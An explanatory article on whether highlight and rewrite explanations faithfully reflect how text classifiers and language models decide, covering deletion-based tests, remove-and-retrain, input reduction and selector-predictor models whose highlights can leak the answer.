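# Do highlighted words or rewritten inputs show why a model decided? Testing the faithfulness of two kinds of explanation

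## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Text classifiers and language models turn writing into an output, such as a label or an answer, through millions or billions of small calculations. Anyone with access to the model can print these calculations, but nobody can read them as reasons. Explainability research, a branch of machine learning, tries to explain why a model produced its output. For models that work on text, the explanation often takes one of two forms. A highlight marks words or sentences of the input without adding anything. A rewrite puts the input into new words by condensing, paraphrasing or editing it, or by rebuilding it from the model's internal state. *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) calls explanations copied from the input "extractive" and newly worded ones "abstractive". Both kinds are easy to read, but it is harder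 to tell whether either shows what the decision was based on.

### One review, three explanations

Take an invented film review:

> My brother picked this horror film. The lead actress is superb and the house looks wonderful. But the script runs dry after forty minutes, and the ending is a bore.

Suppose a sentiment classifier, which labels reviews as positive or negative, labels a film review "negative" with a probability of 82%, and three explanations accompany the result. The first highlights "runs dry" and "bore" in the review. The second condenses the review into one sentence: "Fine acting and a handsome set cannot save a film with a thin script and a dull ending." The third is an edited review, identical to the original except that it now calls the ending "a triumph". The classifier labels this version "positive". Researchers call such an altered input a counterfactual.

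All of them look sensible. Because the classifier is invented too, we can check them against how it works. It gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in the input, and returns "positive" if the sum is above zero. "Superb" and "wonderful" have weights of +1.0 each, "triumph" +1.5, "horror" −1.6, "minutes" −0.9, "script" −0.7 and "bore" −0.3. All other words have a weight of zero. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts the sum s into the probability of a positive label.

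| Version of the review | Sum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| As written | −1.5 | negative, 82% |
| Without "runs dry" and "bore" | −1.2 | negative, 77% |
| Without "horror" | +0.1 | positive, 52% |
| "Bore" changed to "triumph" | +0.3 | positive, 57% |

So the dull ending hardly affected the verdict, and the highlight is wrong. The edited review is harder to judge because it does reverse the verdict. But of the 1.8-point rise in the sum, 1.5 points come from adding "triumph" and only 0.3 from removing "bore". A reader would therefore be wrong to conclude from the reversal that the ending made the original verdict negative.

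Real classifiers show the same pattern as this example with invented weights. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. They trained several classifiers on about 1,700 of the original reviews, including a support vector machine that also adds up word weights. It labelled 80% of unseen original reviews correctly but only 51% of the revised ones, which is no better than guessing. The words that counted most towards a negative label included "horror", "minutes" and "script", while "romantic" and "lives" counted towards a positive one. The crowd workers had left these words unchanged because they have little to do with whether a reviewer liked the film.

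Doubling the number of original reviews raised accuracy on the revised ones to only 54%, while adding revised reviews instead raised it to 87%. The accuracy of BERT, a neural network already trained on much more text, fell only from 87% on original reviews to 82% on revised ones, so the effect was worst in the simpler models of that period. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) still counts such accidental correlations among the failures that a persuasive explanation can hide.

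### Faithful, plausible, accurate

The decision basis of an output is what caused it, meaning the parts of the input that mattered and how the model processed them. For the invented review, it consists of six weighted words and an addition. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it represents the decision basis accurately, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a person, whether or not it is faithful.

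Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept confusing convincing explanations with faithful ones, which they thought was dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that reads well but does not reflect how the program reached the forecast. The judge would be better off with no explanation. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2022), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, point to experiments on this kind of task in which a model relied on race or gender and an unfaithful explanation hid this from users. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, argue that language models make the problem worse, because their size and architecture make it easier for a convincing explanation to miss what happened inside the model.

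Free-text explanations are especially prone to being plausible without being faithful. An example from Gurrapu and colleagues suggests that reading a rationale is not enough to understand a prediction, although they write that it is. The question asks where someone puts food before a long hike, the answer is "backpack", and the rationale is that people use backpacks to carry food and supplies. That is true of backpacks, but it does not tell us which words of the question led the model to its answer. As Jacovi and Goldberg observe, training a text generator on explanations written by people rewards plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness.

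An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the better-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, even though none of the highlights reflect how the model decided.

Rewrites also raise the question of source accuracy, which is whether the new text is true to the original. Researchers who study summarisation often call this faithfulness too, which is unfortunate because a summary can be true to its source and still misrepresent the decision. The condensation above correctly reports that the reviewer praised the acting and found the ending dull. But it omits the genre, which lowered the film's score more than anything else, and gives the dull ending a prominence it did not have in the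 classifier's decision. It does mention the script, but the classifier subtracts 0.7 for the word itself, whether the reviewer calls the script thin or brilliant. Conversely, "a horror film with a script, lasting some minutes" would be a useless summary of the review but a fair description of what counted against the film.

### Explanations made afterwards and explanations built in

Some of these errors are possible only because the explanation was produced too late to affect the model's decision. A post-hoc explanation comes from a procedure applied to a finished model. With a built-in explanation, the developer constrains the model to decide by way of the explanation. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes two camps. One holds that people can explain only models designed to be explained, while the other holds that people can explain any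 model, though perhaps with great difficulty. In practice, industry has mostly sided with the second camp, since firms adopt an existing general-purpose model and think about explanation later.

Sun writes the possible orders of events as probabilities. Let x be the input, y the answer and z an explanation in free text. In the predict-then-explain order, the model draws

y ~ p(y | x), and then z ~ p(z | x, y).

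The answer exists before the explanation does, so z cannot have influenced it. The explain-then-predict order is

z ~ p(z | x), and then y ~ p(y | x, z).

This is less safe than it looks, because x still appears in the second step. The model can take its answer straight from the review and ignore z. The step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer has the same form. The model has to base its answer on the explanation only if the developer removes x, leaving y ~ p(y | z). Even then, we do not learn why the model produced that z and not another.

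The surveys use looser categories, which can mislead. Lyu and colleagues call an explanation built-in if it appears at the same time as the prediction. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, call a method "joint" if the explaining component trains alongside the classifier. Neither condition ensures that the model bases its decision on the explanation.

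Attention computes a weighted sum over a network's internal representations of the words, and researchers long treated its weights as a ready-made highlight. Madsen and colleagues explain that this was unreliable in older networks because an earlier layer had already mixed information between neighbouring words, so a large weight at the position of "film" might be due entirely to "horror" beside it. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs proof, and that researchers should test it as they would any after-the-fact method.

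### Why every test is indirect

We do not need to test explanations of the toy classifier, because we can print its seven weights. A neural network has too many weights to read this way, and they do not correspond to words or reasons in any obvious way. Finding a piece of information inside the network is not enough to explain its decision either, because, as Lyu and colleagues point out, a model may encode information that it does not use. For example, a translation model may represent the grammar of a sentence without using it to translate.

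Jacovi and Goldberg reject outright asking people to grade explanations, arguing that anyone who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation of it would not need the explanation. Comparing highlights with words that human annotators have marked has the same flaw. Annotators given the film review would surely mark "bore", so a highlight of "horror" would score badly even though it is the most faithful single word available.

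The remaining option is to infer the basis for a model's decision from its behaviour, which requires assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three that underlay the tests then in use, but did not endorse these assumptions.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If it holds, a method is unfaithful when it gives different explanations for two models that make identical decisions, and an explanation is unfaithful when it would lead to different decisions from the model's own. The assumption is hard to believe as a general principle, because different reasoning can produce the same answers. For example, a pupil who multiplies six by seven will always get the same result as one who adds seven six times.

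The prediction assumption makes a similar claim about a single model: on similar inputs, it makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. If "forty minutes" in the review is changed to "fifty minutes", the highlight should stay where it was. One counter-example is enough to disprove faithfulness, but no practical number of successes would prove it. The test is also awkward to apply to language, because replacing a word is always a perceptible change, whereas a researcher can brighten an image imperceptibly.

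The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Highlights that give each word a score depend on this assumption. The toy classifier satisfies it, so deleting words from the review gave clear answers. Real language violates it, as in "not a bore", where the effect of "bore" depends on "not". Sun gives an example from fact-checking, where the name "Rodney" supports a verdict because it occurs in both the claim and the evidence. Scoring each occurrence separately misses this match. Some newer highlights therefore score pairs of words or pairs of phrases.

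Since the assumptions hold only in part, Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to eventually fail any strict test. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must differ from the model on some input. They proposed asking instead how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. That seems right, but it requires an agreed scale, which still doesn't exist. Sun trained models to do better on one test of faithfulness for step-by-step reasoning and found that the gains did not consistently carry over to other tests. So when a paper reports that an explanation is faithful, it makes sense to ask which test it passed.

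The tests fall into four families:

- **Delete.** Researchers take the words that an explanation names out of the input, or keep only those words, and measure how far the output moves (the scores known as comprehensiveness and sufficiency).
- **Edit.** They change the input, for instance by inserting a word that flips the verdict, and check whether the explanation reflects the change.
- **Predict.** They show an observer the explanation and measure how much better the observer then predicts the model's other answers, an improvement called simulatability gain.
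- **Reconstruct.** They have a second model rebuild the first model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes between input and output, from the explanation alone, as in a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

Deletion leans most heavily on linearity, and prediction by an observer on the model assumption.

### One decision and a preference

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the verdict on one review would explain only that verdict. It could not establish that the model has a preference, because a preference is a stable tendency to choose one kind of option over another, which can only be found across many choices.

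The toy classifier has a stable tendency, since every review that contains "horror" loses 1.6 points. This tendency concerns the word rather than the genre. If the brother had picked a "ghost story" instead of a "horror film", the sum would have been +0.1 and the verdict positive. Nobody could learn this from the original verdict, however good the highlight. It requires comparing pairs of reviews that differ in the genre but not in the word, and others that differ in the word but not in the genre. The tendency also may not change the verdict, because a review of a horror film with enough praise still comes out positive.

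A language model may recommend a comedy over a horror film because the user mentioned the comedy first. An explanation that cited the order would then be faithful, but it would not be evidence that the model generally favors comedies.

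## Testing highlights by deleting the highlighted words

If a classifier labels a review negative because of the word "horror", deleting that word should make it less certain. Researchers had long tested highlights this way, but they used different datasets and scores, which made their results hard to compare. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) offered a common benchmark with two deletion scores, which later researchers have widely adopted, and seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence.

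### Seven tasks with human highlights

The shortest inputs in ERASER are pairs of sentences, averaging 16 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The longest are reports of clinical trials, averaging almost 4,800 tokens. The model decides whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome. The other five datasets contain film reviews to label as positive or negative, claims to check against source texts, yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, reading questions whose answers depend on several sentences, and multiple-choice questions about common sense.

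In each dataset, people marked the words or sentences that support the correct answer. They mostly agreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 on the six datasets where agreement was measured. Annotators may stop once they have found enough evidence for an answer, so DeYoung and colleagues had people mark all the supporting evidence in at least part of the test data for three of the datasets.

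Since such marks can only test plausibility, the benchmark relies on deletion to test faithfulness.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let x be the input, r the highlight, and y the label that the model predicts from the full input. The two scores are

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r)

Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 on a full review, 0.35 when the highlighted words are deleted, and 0.85 on the highlighted words alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, so the model depended heavily on something in the highlight. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so the highlight alone is nearly enough to produce the original probability. Both scores are good because a faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The naming is awkward, and not everyone uses it the same way. Sun measures sufficiency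 as how often the predicted label stays the same when only the highlight remains, so a higher score is better.

A highlight can do well on one score and badly on the other. If a review has "dreadful" in its first and last lines, the first one alone may be sufficient for the model's verdict, but deleting it changes little because the other remains. Deleting "not" from "not a bore" may reverse the verdict, although the model can infer almost nothing from "not" alone.

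On the toy classifier from the previous section, "horror" is the better highlight by both scores. It has a comprehensiveness of 0.34 and a sufficiency of −0.01, which is negative because the classifier gives the negative verdict a slightly higher probability when "horror" is the only input. "Runs dry" and "bore" together score 0.05 and 0.24. But while deleting a word changes only the sum in the toy classifier, it can have other effects in a neural network.

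### Where the highlights come from

Developers can build a model that selects words to highlight and bases its decision only on those words, and users can ask a language model which words mattered. For an ordinary classifier, researchers usually compute an attribution score for each word and highlight the words with the highest scores.

Attention weights are the scores that need the least extra computation, because the network produces them anyway. Gradient scores measure how steeply the output would change if the vector of numbers representing a word shifted slightly, and they take one forward and one backward pass through the network. Perturbation methods change the input and measure the effect on the output. The simplest, leave-one-out, deletes a single word and records the fall in the predicted label's probability, which is the comprehensiveness of a one-word highlight. It needs a separate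 run for every word. LIME, a popular alternative, runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum of words, to the results. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the prediction among the words, but Palikhe and colleagues note that the computation needed for an exact result grows exponentially with the number of words.

All these methods produce a ranking, so someone has to decide how many words to highlight. DeYoung and colleagues suggest the average length of the human highlights in each dataset. They also average the deletion scores over highlights containing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, so that the result depends less on one cut-off. For a BERT-based classifier of film reviews, they obtained these averages:

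| Source of the highlight | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with human marks (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random words | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME had the best deletion scores, but its highlights matched the human marks hardly better than random words did. Attention matched the human marks best but scored lowest of the three methods on comprehensiveness. It also looked better on the film reviews than on the other tasks. In the fact-checking task, its scores were almost identical to those of random words, and on the sentence pairs its sufficiency was worse than theirs (0.583 against 0.487).

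LIME led on comprehensiveness in most of the other tasks too. Some of that lead may be because LIME finds important words by removing words from the input, and the comprehensiveness test also removes words.

### What remains when the unimportant words go

Low sufficiency is supposed to mean that the highlight contains the evidence for the prediction. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) had already given a reason to doubt this. Its method, called input reduction, repeatedly removes the word with the lowest importance score and recalculates the scores, for as long as the prediction stays the same. The words that remain should be the ones that matter.

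One of their models was given a paragraph saying that John Jacob Astor IV gave Nikola Tesla money for a lighting system and that Tesla spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. After input reduction cut the question down to "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

This result was not unusual. A search for the shortest possible remainders cut questions about paragraphs and questions about images to an average of 2.3 words each, and the second sentence in sentence pairs to 1.5. People did much worse with the shortened inputs. Their score on the paragraph questions, with partial credit for overlapping answers, fell from 81 to 32. When Feng and colleagues showed crowd workers a reduced question beside one with randomly deleted words, the workers chose each about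 equally often, except that they mildly preferred the reduced questions about images.

If we highlight only "did" in the question, the sufficiency is 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13. That is better than the score for highlighting the whole question, which is zero by definition. So a good sufficiency score shows that the model gives the same answer when given only the highlighted words, but not that those words were the reason for its answer to the full question.

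A more charitable reading is that the model never relied much on the question. Feng and colleagues give an example that partly supports this. Asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, a model ranked "Broncos" as the least important word and remained about 90% confident without it, even though the paragraph describes two teams that practised in different places. They attribute this to a fault in the model rather than the importance score, which correctly showed that "Broncos" had little effect. But this reading does not explain why the ranking changes as words are removed. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after just one other word, the lowest-ranked, was removed. The words that support a prediction on a shortened question may therefore have played a different role in the full question.

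Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to overconfidence, since models are not usually trained to be uncertain about nonsensical inputs. When they trained their models to be uncertain about reduced inputs, the shortest versions of questions about a paragraph that preserved the answer grew from an average of 2.3 words to 5.0, and accuracy on normal questions did not fall.

Comprehensiveness should detect many of these false highlights, because the surviving words are generally not the ones that attribution methods rank highest in the full input. But the comprehensiveness score also depends on how the model responds to text with missing words.

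### The objection from unfamiliar inputs

If a classifier trained on complete reviews becomes less confident when half the words are deleted, those words may have mattered, or the input may be too unlike its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this second effect can be in image classification in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.7% of normal test photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the image input with a constant value. New networks trained on equally damaged photographs reached 63.5%, which shows that most of the information needed for the task was still in the pictures, but the original network could not use it.

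Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree with the conclusion but not with the argument. They say that, for a particular trained model, removing the words unambiguously caused the fall in confidence. Asking what would have happened if the model had been trained on such inputs means asking about a different model.

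Their own objection is that people expect a highlight to reflect what the model learned from its training data, but on inputs unlike that data, the output also depends on things nobody intends a highlight to convey, such as the random numbers that training started from. Hase and colleagues imagine a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To test a word, a researcher replaces it with a special mask symbol, so every comparison is with the model's output for that symbol alone. Nothing in the training data determines that output, because the symbol never appeared there.

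Suppose two training runs each produce a model that gives "awful" a 0.95 probability of being negative. For the mask symbol alone, one model happens to give a negative probability of 0.50 and the other gives 0.90. The comprehensiveness of "awful" is then 0.45 for the first model and 0.05 for the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

This version of the objection seems better to me because it applies even to a researcher who cares about only one model. Attribution scores have a similar weakness before anyone tests them. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reports that they can systematically favour certain words or positions, depending on the attribution method, model type and random seed, and that newer models are not necessarily less prone to this.

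How words are removed also matters. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words from inputs in five ways and measured how much accuracy two kinds of model lost. Replacing words with the mask symbol, or blocking the network's attention to them, reduced accuracy the least. Cutting them out of the text, as earlier evaluations typically did, lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points more than the best method, and setting their vectors to zero lowered it by up to 10.5 points more.

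### Two remedies and what they cost

One reply is to retrain the model, as Hooker and colleagues do in a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR ranks the parts of every input by importance, removes the top share from both the training and the test data, and trains a new model from scratch. If the new model does badly, the removed parts carried information that the others could not replace. In a small artificial dataset with four useful features out of sixteen, they ranked the useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed these features without retraining, so the worst possible ranking looked informative. When they retrained, accuracy held until they began removing the useful ones.

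ROAR's most obvious drawback is the amount of computing it requires. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each. A more serious problem is that ROAR measures new models, not the one that made the decision. It also evaluates large sets of highlights together, so it can't show whether the highlight on one review is right. Redundancy is also a problem, because if "dreadful" occurs twice and a method highlights only one occurrence, the new model can learn from the other.

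*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) dealt with redundancy in text by recalculating the importance scores after each round of removal. It compared four attribution methods on eight datasets and found that faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. A better ROAR score does not always mean a better explanation. In experiments on images, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that processing the highlights in ways that added no information about the model could often improve the score, and that blurrier highlights tended to score better.

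The alternative is to train the model on inputs with gaps before the test. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training example with most of its words removed. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets and changed the deletion scores considerably. One of their methods for finding highlights, random search, tries random sets of words within a fixed computing budget and keeps the set with the best score. On sentence pairs, its highlights had an average sufficiency of −1.5 percentage points with the ordinary model, so the fragments preserved the model's full confidence. With the model trained on gaps, the figure was 15.4. Random search also lost comprehensiveness on every dataset in their main comparison, by up to 24 points. Much of the highlights' apparent quality had come from the ordinary models' erratic behaviour on fragments, as one would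 expect from input reduction.

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with a random share of the words masked, anywhere from none to all, in half of each batch. The model lost no accuracy on normal text across 16 datasets, though it needed up to about twice as many passes through the training data. This lets researchers test highlights on the same model that will be in use, without retraining it for each highlight. In this setting, methods that themselves mask words gave the most faithful highlights. On short film-review excerpts, leave-one-out achieved 55% of the theoretical best score, compared with 40% for a simple gradient method, when both ignored whether a word counted for or against the label.

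Masked training requires the developer's cooperation, because it cannot show that a highlight is faithful for a model already trained in the usual way. The method also does not transfer directly to models that generate text one word at a time, because these do not normally have a mask symbol. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest that telling such a model that parts of the text are redacted might be enough, but they leave this to future work.

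### Deletion scores on language models since 2025

Researchers still use deletion scores to rank attribution methods for language models. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), a new method wins all 40 comparisons on two datasets with 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Both scores used in these comparisons are based on the assumption that removing important input should make the original output less likely. The results are some evidence that the new method's ranking is better than its rivals' rankings, but the comparisons have the same problems described above.

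Some newer tests hide part of each word's vector instead of deleting whole words. *Noiser* (2025), which proposes another attribution method, uses "soft" scores that mask parts of a word's vector at random in proportion to the word's importance. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a flaw in such scores. If one method gives words an average importance of 0.6 and another gives them 0.2, the sufficiency test keeps about 60% of the words for the first method and 20% for the second. The first method may score higher only because the model sees more of the text. Huang and Chan rescale the importance scores so that both methods keep the same expected share. After this correction, no attribution method was consistently best at sufficiency on the Llama and Mistral models in their main experiments.

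Comparisons between models need similar caution. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) points out that the highest and lowest deletion scores any highlight can achieve depend on the model. If a model's decision depends a little on each of fifty words, even a faithful five-word highlight will not be very comprehensive. A lower score for that model would not show that its explanations are worse.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) is the most direct check on whether deletion scores can be trusted. Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient highlights on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each test, they kept the top 20% of tokens, measured how much of the prediction remained, and compared the result with 50 random sets of the same size. A highlight's win rate is the share of random sets it beats. They ran the tests once by deleting the other tokens and once by replacing them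 with tokens from other texts, which preserves the length of the input.

Their example is the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", with "gorgeous" and "seductive" highlighted. The model scores the full phrase 0.78 for positive sentiment and an empty input 0.50. Deleting the other words lowers the score to 0.72, so the highlight preserves (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the signal and beats 92% of the random sets. When the other words are replaced with filler instead, the highlight preserves 39% of the signal and beats 68% of the random sets.

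For attention highlights, the choice between deleting and replacing words moved the win rate across 55%, Basu and Chakraborty's threshold for positive evidence, in five of 28 combinations of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, a Llama 3.2 model on sentence pairs, the highlights beat 86% of random sets under deletion but only 43% under replacement. For a Qwen 2.5 model on the same task, both figures were about 77%. Most disagreements were much smaller than Llama's, and on short texts the median gap was under two percentage points. Deletion scores on these models therefore have some value, but a single score can be badly wrong, and readers can't tell from the score alone. The win rate can also depend on the wording of the prompt. For GPT-2 on short reviews, it ranged from 43% to 73% across five prompts.

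Basu and Chakraborty also report that highlights did worse than random words in 18 of 56 deletion tests, and they warn that such highlights actively mislead users. That warning is a little strong, since most of the 18 win rates lie between 40% and 50%, which suggests the highlights are closer to useless than misleading. Most of the 18 tests involved gradient highlights, which often did worse because they favoured function words such as "a" at the start of a sentence.

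DeYoung and colleagues had already published average scores for random highlights, so the comparison with random words is not as new as Basu and Chakraborty suggest. But a researcher who reports only a raw comprehensiveness score for a new model leaves that comparison out. In a separate experiment on ten larger models, Basu and Chakraborty removed steps from the models' written reasoning instead of words from the input. They compared raw deletion scores with win rates in 120 tests, and the two led to different verdicts on comprehensiveness in 44% of cases. In nearly all of those cases, the raw score was favourable and the win rate was not, because removing random parts of the reasoning did about as much damage.

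## Models that may read only their own highlights

Deletion tests are hard to interpret when a model was never trained on fragments. Developers can avoid this problem by building a model that always decides from a fragment of the input and showing users that fragment as the explanation.

### A selector and a predictor

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built such a model from two neural networks, a selector and a predictor. They trained it on beer reviews from a website whose users also rate each beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste. The selector reads the whole review and picks some of its words. The predictor receives only those words and predicts a rating. If a beer got five stars for appearance, the selector should pick a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

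Nobody shows the selector which words to pick. Both networks learn from the reviews and ratings alone, by minimising a cost. Let y be the true rating, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and ŷ the predicted one. Let m_t be 1 if the selector picks the t-th word and 0 if it does not. For a single rating, the cost is

cost = (ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σ m_t + λ₂ Σ |m_t − m_{t−1}|

The first term grows as the prediction gets worse. The second counts the selected words, and the third counts the switches between selected and unselected words. The developer sets λ₁ and λ₂ to control how much length and scatter matter. Three neighbouring words in the middle of a review add a penalty of 3λ₁ + 2λ₂, while three scattered words add 3λ₁ + 6λ₂, so training pushes the selector towards short phrases.

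The reviews average 145 words, which allows about 2¹⁴⁵ possible highlights, too many to try. The selector therefore gives each word a probability of being picked. During training, Lei and colleagues drew a few highlights at random from these probabilities and used their average effect on the objective to adjust both networks.

In about 1,000 of the reviews, annotators had marked which sentences discuss which aspect of the beer. Of the words the model selected for appearance, 96% came from sentences about appearance. The figures were 95% for smell and 80% for palate. For highlights based on attention, they were 81% for appearance, 88% for smell and 65% for palate.

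These percentages measure plausibility. The argument for faithfulness is based on the design, because words that the predictor never receives cannot affect what it does. In the earlier notation, the predictor draws y ~ p(y | z), where z is the highlight. Researchers came to call such highlights "faithful by construction". *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) still says the design ensures that the selected words were responsible for the classification.

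### FRESH trains the parts separately

Training the two networks together is erratic because they learn from random samples of highlights. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, trained one version of Lei and colleagues' design from five random starting points. On sentences from film reviews, its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect classification, ranged from 0.49 to 0.83. Their alternative, FRESH, has three steps:

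1. Train a classifier on the full texts and compute an importance score for every token, using attention weights or gradients.
2. Keep the tokens with the highest scores, or the unbroken passage with the highest total score, and throw the rest of the text away. The length of the highlight roughly matches that of human highlights where these exist, and is otherwise 20% of the text.
3. Train a second classifier on the shortened texts only. This classifier makes the decisions.

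The importance scores do not have to be faithful to the first classifier, because users never see its predictions. Even if attention explains that classifier badly, it may still pick out passages that the second classifier can learn from.

The table gives the average F1 score of the best variant of each design.

| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
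| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Topic of news articles | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Outcomes of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of full film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Reading questions | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH gave up little on long texts. On single sentences, the shortfall from a perfect score nearly doubled.

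Jain and colleagues then had people do the predictor's task. Three crowd workers tried to work out the label from each highlight, for 100 film reviews and 100 reading questions. On the film reviews, their majority answer was right 92% of the time with FRESH's unbroken passages, 88% with passages from Lei and colleagues' design, and 99% with human highlights. But random passages of the same length already gave 84%. On the reading questions, the majority answer was right 69% of the time with FRESH's passages and 65% with random ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 100 examples. Workers also found unbroken passages easier to read than scattered tokens. People can often do the task from these highlights, but that does not show how the predictor does it.

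### A verdict hidden in the punctuation

The predictor sees only the highlighted words, but the selector sees the whole input. Lei and colleagues' training objective doesn't prevent the selector from predicting the label itself and encoding it in its choice of words to highlight.

The review of the horror film contains three full stops and one comma. A selector could add up the toy classifier's seven word weights, then highlight the last full stop if the sum is below zero and a comma otherwise. The predictor could have learned that a full stop means "negative" and a comma means "positive".

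The weights in the review add up to −1.5, so the selector sends the predictor only "." and the predictor returns "negative". If we change "horror film" to "ghost story", the sum rises to +0.1, the selector sends "," instead, and the verdict becomes "positive". The word "horror" settled the original verdict, even though the predictor never received it and used only the highlight.

Training can even reward this arrangement. For the predictor to do the addition itself, the selector would have to pass on all six weighted words in the review. No two of them are adjacent, so the penalty is 6λ₁ + 12λ₂. The penalty for passing on only the last full stop is λ₁ + λ₂, because the text ends before the highlighting has to switch off again. Both highlights lead to the same verdict, so the penalties meant to make highlights readable favour the full stop, which gives a reader no information.

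The full stop also has perfect sufficiency, because the predictor needs nothing else. Its low comprehensiveness is a better warning. If we delete it and run both networks again, the selector picks another full stop and the verdict stays the same. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) point out in *REFER* that selector-predictor designs guarantee sufficiency but not comprehensiveness.

This is an example of answer leakage, in which an explanation passes on the answer itself instead of the evidence for it. A highlight can leak the answer through the choice of tokens, their positions or their number. Even an empty highlight can leak it, if the predictor has learned that an empty highlight stands for one of the labels. Newly written text can simply state the answer.

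### One pixel for a digit

Trained networks do develop such codes. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) tested L2X, which trains a selector and a predictor together, on images of handwritten digits. The selector could pass only one of each image's 784 pixels to the predictor, yet the predictor identified the correct digit 96.0% of the time. One pixel's brightness cannot distinguish ten digits that well, so the selector must have encoded the digit in the pixel's position.

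Jethani and colleagues also proved that joint training leads to this result if it succeeds completely. Suppose the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features (pixels or words) as labels, and the penalty grows with the number of selected features. Then the best solution selects at most one feature, because the selector can classify the input itself and use the feature's position to indicate the label. If the input leaves the label uncertain, different combinations of features can represent different probabilities. In practice, training often stops short of the best solution, so a better training procedure could make the highlights worse.

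A second proof concerns features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, makes heart images the most informative, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to choose which images to highlight without highlighting the level itself. In artificial data with a feature of this kind, three jointly trained methods selected that feature in 24% to 62% of cases, although it mattered in every case.

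Jethani and colleagues proposed a check called EVAL-X to detect codes. It trains a separate model on inputs with a random half of the features masked, then tests that model on the highlights. The separate model was never trained with the selector, so it cannot have learned a code from it. Under this check, accuracy on the single pixels chosen by L2X fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about as good as guessing. ROAR, the remove-and-retrain procedure, could miss the problem because it trains its new model on the highlights, and that model can learn the code too.

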